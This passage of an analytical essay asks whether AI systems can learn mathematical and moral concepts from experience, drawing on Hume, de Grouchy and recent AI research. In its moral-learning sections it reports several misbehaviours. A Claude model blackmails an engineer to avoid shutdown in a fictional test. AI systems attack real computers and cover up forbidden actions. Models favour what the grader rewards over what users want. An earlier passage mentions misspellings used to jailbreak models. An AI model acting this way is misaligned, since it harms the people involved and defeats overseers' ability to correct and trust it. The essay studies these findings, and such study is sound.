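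The result counters the claim that only a built-in system of symbols can produce systematic behaviour. However, the training episodes gave the network intensive practice in the skill being tested, so an empiricist has to argue that ordinary childhood provides similar practice. This is plausible, since children constantly hear familiar words in new combinations. The network's failure with longer sequences suggests that it had learned to fill familiar patterns with new words, not to apply a rule any number of times.

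Large language models get varied practice from ordinary text. Griffiths and colleagues report that about 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a 2019 model, had a grammatical structure that no training sentence shared. They think networks are closer than ever to people at combining ideas, but still behind. In the studies they review, misspellings or unusual capital letters could make a model comply with a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse. Image generators still do worse with unfamiliar arrangements.

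Tenenbaum and McCoy combined the weights of networks trained on pairs of numbers. They did the same with networks trained on sequences of M's followed by Q's, where each pattern specified whether the count of each letter was odd or even. Combining the weights worked better when they described a pattern by whether the running total was odd or even after each letter than when they described the two counts separately. The networks had something like reusable parts, but probably not the ones a person would name first. The networks also didn't recombine these parts themselves, because the researchers did the arithmetic on the weights.

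GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on ARC's games, which come without instructions. This is stronger evidence that a model can handle new rules, because it had to discover how each game worked. But the games still involve objects, movement and goals, which are familiar from its training.

### The proof of the local smoothing conjecture

In 2018 Buckner acknowledged that rationalists doubted whether general-purpose mechanisms could learn the categories that people use in geometry and arithmetic. He was also unsure about number and logical validity. Much of modern mathematics is even further from sensory experience.

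The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, concerns waves in any number of dimensions. It implies that a wave can focus very sharply only for a short time, so it is much less concentrated at a typical moment. OpenAI announced a proof by its models on 26 October 2026 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and the new proof covers every dimension. Its key step is the construction of a new auxiliary differential equation. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how small a region can be if a needle can point in every direction inside it.

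What the model learned in training, the number of arguments it tried, and the program that checked the proof could all have contributed to this success. The checker's role at the end is the clearest. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a version in the formal language Lean the next day, so Lean confirmed an argument that the model had already found. The order was the same for the results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August. But a checker may have helped earlier by rewarding correct proofs during training, as one did for AlphaProof.

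The amount of search seems to have been modest in similar cases. The text used for the August solutions would have cost about $2,000 in total at OpenAI's prices. On 6 October the company released hundreds more papers. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) put the average computation per result at about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use. They report that the model produced full or partial solutions to 372 of the about 4,000 problems it had worked on.

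That leaves a large role for training, about which OpenAI has said little. Marcus (2026) objected in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the October release could be a step towards general intelligence or just a clever use of Lean and artificial training data. One earlier result counts against the narrower explanation. OpenAI reported that a general-purpose model, neither trained specifically for mathematics nor set up to search through proof strategies, had disproved a conjecture in discrete geometry. To separate the contributions properly, the company would have to train similar models with and without rewards from a proof checker, and vary how long each could work on a problem.

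In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes one of his favourite techniques, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He found it in two of the models' October solutions, to problems that "could not be farther apart". A model that can apply the technique to both has learned more than the cases in which mathematicians had already used it. It can recognise when a method applies across very different subjects, much as image models tolerate nuisance variation in images.

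These results are strong evidence that a system can acquire highly abstract concepts by learning and use them in new ways. They don't show that sensory experience is enough to produce such concepts, because the models learned from the writings of mathematicians, who may have started with innate ideas of number and space. A nativist can therefore accept the proof and still ask where the first mathematicians got their concepts.

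In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, Calegari (2026) finds "tremendous ideas" in the October papers, along with terrible writing and some errors. He says they made "barely a dent" in the general problems of the Langlands program, a network of conjectures linking number theory to other fields. He argues that even solving all of those problems wouldn't complete number theory, just as the periodic table didn't complete chemistry. Mathematicians also have to decide which concepts and questions are worth pursuing, and they can't use a proof checker to do that.

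### Tasks that no program can check

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks with easily verifiable results and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence comes from an experiment in which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished research papers, six days, and $3,000 to spend on using the model. The original authors then graded the agents' papers.

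The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas close to the authors' own, then dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Other AI systems that the agents asked for reviews identified many of the same problems as the human reviewers. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours. An agent using GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in similar ways.

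The experiment covered only two papers, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. Newer models may do better, but more recent tests also found a gap. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

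An empiricist can explain the gap as a difference in practice. A checker can reward millions of attempts at proofs and programs, while the value of a research direction may take years to become clear. If this explanation is right, training with good feedback on research decisions should narrow the gap. But human researchers develop judgement from far fewer projects than the number of proofs a model practises on. If models need vastly more feedback than people to reach the same level, nativists can again argue that people start with biases the models lack.

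## Whether moral concepts and values can be learned from experience

No program can check whether an action is wrong, and nobody sees wrongness as they see a colour. In the *Treatise*, Hume asked readers to examine a wilful murder from every side. They would find motives, passions and thoughts, but no vice, until they looked at their own reaction and found "a sentiment of disapprobation". On this view, the idea of vice copies a feeling, as the Copy Principle requires. Hume's followers then have to explain how people come to have such feelings about strangers, and whether a machine could learn morality without such feelings.

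### Sympathy from Hume to de Grouchy

Hume's explanation starts with sympathy, by which he meant the spread of feelings from one person to another. Seeing someone's tears gives an observer the idea of grief, which can become vivid enough to turn into actual grief. This happens more easily with family than with strangers, so Hume added that people correct their sentiments by judging character from a general point of view.

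In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith gave the imagination a larger role. An observer imagines being in the other person's situation, and can therefore blush for someone too rude to feel ashamed. Smith also thought that people learn moral rules by generalising. They detest particular murders before they have a rule against murder, and form the rule when they find that they disapprove of every act of that kind.

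Sophie de Grouchy (1764–1822), who translated Smith's book into French, thought he had described sympathy without finding its cause. She published her own theory with the translation in 1798. de Grouchy, in *Letters on Sympathy*, explained the sharing of pain as follows:

1. Physical pain combines a local hurt with a general feeling of distress, which can continue after the hurt stops.
2. Remembering a pain brings back the general distress.
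3. Very different pains produce much the same distress. With repeated experience, a child forms an abstract idea of pain, and this idea alone can revive the feeling.
4. Signs that someone else is in pain call up the idea.
5. The child therefore feels distress at another's pain.

De Grouchy's theory of sympathy needs only memory, abstraction and the capacity to feel pain, so it suits an origin empiricist better than Hume's or Smith's. According to the philosopher Sandrine Bergès in *Empathy in Sophie de Grouchy (1764–1822)*, de Grouchy traced sympathy to the physical relationship between a baby and its nurse. The baby first minds its nurse's pain because that pain may affect its feeding, and later learns to feel for people it doesn't depend on. De Grouchy thought this later step required reflection, and she wanted laws to promote equality of wealth partly so that everyone would have time to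 reflect.

De Grouchy's theory is weakest on the step from distress to concern. It explains why another's pain is unpleasant to watch, but not fully why anyone stays to help. De Grouchy herself observed that a child who sees someone in pain may cry out and run away. In 1981 the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues had women watch "Elaine" apparently receive electric shocks, then offered them the chance to take her place. When the women were free to leave, 91% of those who believed that Elaine was like them volunteered, but only 18% of those who believed she was different did. When they would have had to keep watching if they declined, the figures were 82% and 64%. For some of the women, then, leaving relieved their distress as well as helping would have.

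### Buckner's proposal for machines

Buckner draws on de Grouchy for his model of artificial social understanding. He starts with a newborn's dependence on its caregiver, whereas many psychologists have argued that social intelligence evolved because it helped animals outwit their rivals. *Human infants are coupled in dependency with their caregivers*, a set of reading notes, quotes him as saying that newborns lack even "a developed body schema" to tell them where their own bodies end. They can therefore share a caregiver's feelings without inferring them. The philosopher Patricia Churchland has proposed a biological basis for a similar view. In *Patricia Smith Churchland*, she describes social attachment, which depends on the hormones oxytocin and vasopressin, as the platform for moral norms that people learn after birth.

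Buckner (2023), in *Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning*, calls his own suggestions for building such agents speculative, and Rushing and Herrmann want more detail. One simple version would give an agent this reward:

total reward = own reward + λ × estimated wellbeing of the caregiver

If the designers fix λ above zero, they have built in concern for others. If the agent has to learn λ because contented caregivers provide more, its concern may disappear once it can look after itself. Buckner could accept a fixed λ as part of an innate faculty of sympathy, since it contains no concepts and could apply to any creature with feelings. Laurence and Margolis might reply that a system for responding to other minds is the kind of special-purpose equipment that nativists propose.

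### Moral grammar

The legal scholar John Mikhail thinks moral judgement depends on innate rules, much as Chomsky thinks grammar does. His best-known evidence comes from two cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, a bystander can stop it only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. In a large online survey that Marc Hauser, Mikhail and colleagues reported in 2007, about 85% of people accepted diverting the trolley and about 12% accepted pushing the man. Most of those who judged the cases differently couldn't give an adequate reason.

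Mikhail proposes that people unconsciously analyse an action into causes, intentions, means and side effects, and then apply rules to that analysis. The death on the side track is a side effect, while on the footbridge the man's body is the means of stopping the trolley. Young children already distinguish acts with the same outcome by the intention behind them, though nobody teaches them a theory of means and side effects. Mikhail concludes from this poverty of the moral stimulus that the principles are innate.

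The structure of the action can't be the whole explanation. In 2009 Joshua Greene and colleagues found that 31% of people approved of pushing the man, but 63% approved of using a distant switch to drop him through a trapdoor, although both actions use him as a means. A sentimentalist can explain the difference by saying that pushing someone feels worse. Children may also have more evidence from which to learn these distinctions than Mikhail supposes.

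### How examples can favour a narrow rule

Many moral rules forbid causing a harm but not allowing it. In *Rational Rules* (2021), the philosopher Shaun Nichols argues that children could work out such distinctions statistically. They are not explicitly taught the difference, but they can infer it from the choice of examples.

Suppose there are four harms (hitting, taking, breaking and making a mess) and four ways to be involved: doing it, letting a brother do it, letting a stranger do it, and failing to put it right. That makes 16 cases. A narrow rule forbids only the four in which the child does the harm, while a wide rule forbids all 16. An adult scolds the child on three occasions, each time for something the child did. Both rules fit. But if the adult's examples are a random selection from the forbidden cases, each has a probability of 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/16 under the wide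 one:

(1/4)³ ÷ (1/16)³ = (16/4)³ = 64

The examples favour the narrow rule by 64 to 1, because under the wide rule it would be unlikely that all three concerned the child's own acts. Even a child who first thought the wide rule ten times as likely should now think the narrow one 6.4 times as likely. A single scolding for letting a brother hit someone would show that the narrow rule is wrong.

Nichols and his colleagues searched transcripts of adults talking to children and found that nearly all the relevant examples concerned what somebody did. This is a good answer to the claim that children lack the evidence, at least for the distinction between doing and allowing.

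The calculation depends on several assumptions about the child, however. To frame both rules, the child needs the concepts of harm, doing and allowing. It also needs some starting probabilities, and it has to take a scolding as evidence of a rule rather than of a bad mood. Finally, it has to assume that adults choose examples because the rule forbids them. If adults instead comment on whatever the child happens to do, three scoldings are equally likely under both rules, and the ratio is 1 instead of 64. Nichols's argument removes the need for an innate rule about doing and allowing, but a nativist can still claim that the concepts the child uses to state the rule are innate.

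### Delphi and later tests

In 2021, Liwei Jiang, Yejin Choi and colleagues presented Delphi, a direct attempt to teach a network moral judgement from examples. They further trained a language model with 11 billion weights on 1.7 million examples of people's judgements about everyday situations. Given a new situation, Delphi answered with a phrase such as "it's wrong". People who checked its answers accepted 92.1% of them, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3 when it was given no examples.

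Delphi could adjust to context. It labelled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save your child okay, and killing a bear to please your child wrong. But members of the public found that it rated genocide as acceptable if the question added that this made everybody happy. It also rated being a white man as more morally acceptable than being a black woman. Delphi apparently relied on cheerful wording as a cue that usually goes with the right answer, much as image classifiers rely on elephant skin in a picture of a cat. Its rating of white men above black women shows prejudices in its text or its training examples, which a moral learner will also absorb if it has no way to criticise its teachers.

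The amount of teaching also far exceeded what a child receives. A child would need about 260 judgements a day to reach 1.7 million by the age of 18.

Later models did better without training specifically for moral judgement. In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 actions correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. In a 2025 study by Dillion and others, people judged GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral and thoughtful than that of the New York Times's ethics columnist. But the models hadn't learned to draw every moral distinction as people do. Vanessa Cheung and colleagues reported in 2025 that four language models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. The models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a dilemma could reverse their advice. The researchers traced these biases to the training that turns a model into a chatbot.

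These results support empiricism about moral concepts in the weak sense that a system can learn to predict most human verdicts without anyone programming in a moral grammar. Like the mathematical proofs, they provide little evidence about where people first got the concepts.

### Knowing what is wrong and caring about it

Hume would not have been satisfied with accurate verdicts. He argued that morality can't come from reason alone, because moral views influence what people do and reason alone can't move anyone to act. Someone could predict perfectly what others will condemn and still not care about it. In a small study from 2010, Maaike Cima and colleagues found that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did. If that is right, a lack of moral knowledge doesn't explain their behavior.

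Language models that act as agents can show the same gap. Researchers at Anthropic give models fictional office emails from which they learn that an engineer is about to shut them down and is having an affair. In one transcript, a Claude model observed that using the affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", and then chose to use it because being shut down would end its ability to pursue its goal. It had the concept of blackmail and applied it correctly. The concept just didn't decide what it did. (Whether a model feels anything is a separate question. To be moved by a value here means only that the value affects which action the model takes.)

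### Why behaviour can't reveal preferences by itself

In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that a system can't learn what people value by watching what they do unless it makes further assumptions. They treated a person as a reward, which measures what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. Observers see only the actions. Someone who always chooses tea over coffee might prefer tea and choose well, or prefer coffee and consistently choose badly.

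| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Tea |
| Always picks tea | 0 | 0 | Tea |

The same trick works for any behaviour. The action that maximises a reward R also minimises −R, so a perfectly rational agent with reward R and a perfectly anti-rational agent with reward −R act alike in every situation. Observing more behaviour can't distinguish them, and neither can asking them what they want, because saying "I like tea" is another action that both agents would take.

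Every learner needs some bias, and a general preference for simplicity usually helps a lot. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this preference fails when the learner tries to infer what people value from their behavior, because absurd explanations of the behavior are about as simple as the sensible one, or simpler. The learner also needs an assumption about people, for example that they more or less know how to get what they want.

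De Grouchy's theory suggests where a child might get an assumption for interpreting other people's behavior. If the sight of someone screaming revives the child's own distress, the child has no reason to consider that the person may be enjoying it. An empiricist can say that the child extends its own case to others, which is itself an assumption, but a broad one. Language models can learn a similar assumption from text, since the people who wrote it explain each other's actions by what they want.

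### Several goals that fit the same training

Developers who train a system by reward face a similar ambiguity. In 2021 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which it had to reach a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully and ran to the right-hand end, often ignoring the coin. This kind of failure, in which a system's skills generalise without the intended goal, is now called goal misgeneralisation. The training levels hadn't distinguished "get the coin" from "go right". The agent did much better when a few of them had the coin in a random place, so, as with Hume's marble globe, learning the right distinction took contrasting examples.

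Such mistakes are more likely in moral training, because many motives produce the same good behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) compared ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 not to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame people for crimes. The table gives the model's average rate of misbehaviour in fictional tests of all three.

| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
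|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with an AI that behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with an AI that also gives ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More dilemmas with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas themselves | 3 million | 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone had surprisingly little effect, though the examples closely resembled the test. Training worked better when it included reasons. Training on advice was the most efficient, even though it least resembled the test, because the user had to decide what to do and the model only gave advice. It also produced the best results on a broader audit of the model's behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered too, since misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution.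 The constitution is Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave, including being honest and not undermining human oversight.

Smith thought that people form moral rules from their reactions to particular cases. These results suggest that moral rules are hard to learn from cases without such reactions or an explanation to replace them. An example of an AI ignoring a chance to blackmail someone fits both "respect people's privacy" and "don't get involved". Stating the AI's reason rules out the second reading. Parents give a similar kind of explanation when they tell a child how the other person feels.

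However, the model is very unlikely to have learned what privacy or honesty is from a few million tokens. It already had those concepts from the text it first trained on. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*, contrasts this with evolution. Natural selection could not turn genetic fitness into a motive for animals because they had no concept of it, whereas an AI trained on human writing already represents goodness and many other things people care about. On this account, later training selects which of its existing concepts will guide the model.

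Some of Kutasov and colleagues' other results support this. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of admirable AIs cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so its good behaviour may have depended partly on the Claude character. Even the later Claude Opus 4.5 answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe, which suggests it had learned what the values were more fully than it had adopted them.

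### How far the training reaches

Kutasov and colleagues also found that the improvements survived later reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved models on several other tests of alignment (how well a system's behaviour fits what people intend). Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, after only 100 training steps. The effects were much weaker in two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data weren't good enough for those models, which also had less room to improve.

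By December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less encouraged. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He mentions AI systems that attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. The May results show that broad moral generalisation is possible, but the December assessment is a better guide to how reliable it is because it covers far more than three kinds of fictional crime.

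### Which traits spread

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen traits that nobody meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks them with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form the equation is

change in average trait = Cov(w, t) / average w

Here t is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if not, and w is the factor by which training multiplies the answer's probability. Suppose a model has four equally likely answers. The two correct ones happen to be cheerful and have a w of 1.2, and the other two have a w of 0.8. The covariance is 0.1 and the average w is 1, so the probability of a cheerful answer rises from 50% to 60%, even though the reward depended only on correctness. If no answer is cheerful, the covariance is zero and the trait can't spread, however useful it would be.

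The last point limits what reward can teach. Reward can make concern for others more common in a model that sometimes shows it, but cannot reinforce it in a model that never does. Current models get their initial range of behavior from text. A blank learner would need another source, such as random exploration or innate sympathy.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general way to measure the pressures that make traits spread. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work everywhere. If a developer divides 1,000 training steps equally among 100 tasks, a habit that helps with one task gets 10 chances to earn reward, while a strategy that helps with all of them gets 1,000. Kutasov and colleagues found that their model improved faster when they made its training more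 varied by adding unused tools and a wider range of instructions. But finding out what the grader rewards is also a strategy that works everywhere, and in the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety makes this reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first.

The evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experiment on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training. They taught each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and later versions followed the grader more. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect.

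De Grouchy feared the same outcome in children, and reproached parents who were more eager to see their children please a social circle than grow indignant at injustice. Contrasting examples, which taught the game-playing agent to look for the coin, are harder to provide here. Doing right differs from pleasing the grader only when the grader is wrong, and then the grader's reward teaches the model the wrong lesson. If de Grouchy is right, children have a second source of correction, because another person's pain troubles them even when every adult approves. Current training has no obvious equivalent. An empiricist who wants machines to acquire values as people do therefore has good reason to take up Buckner's suggestion, and to say how much of sympathy the designers would have to build in.
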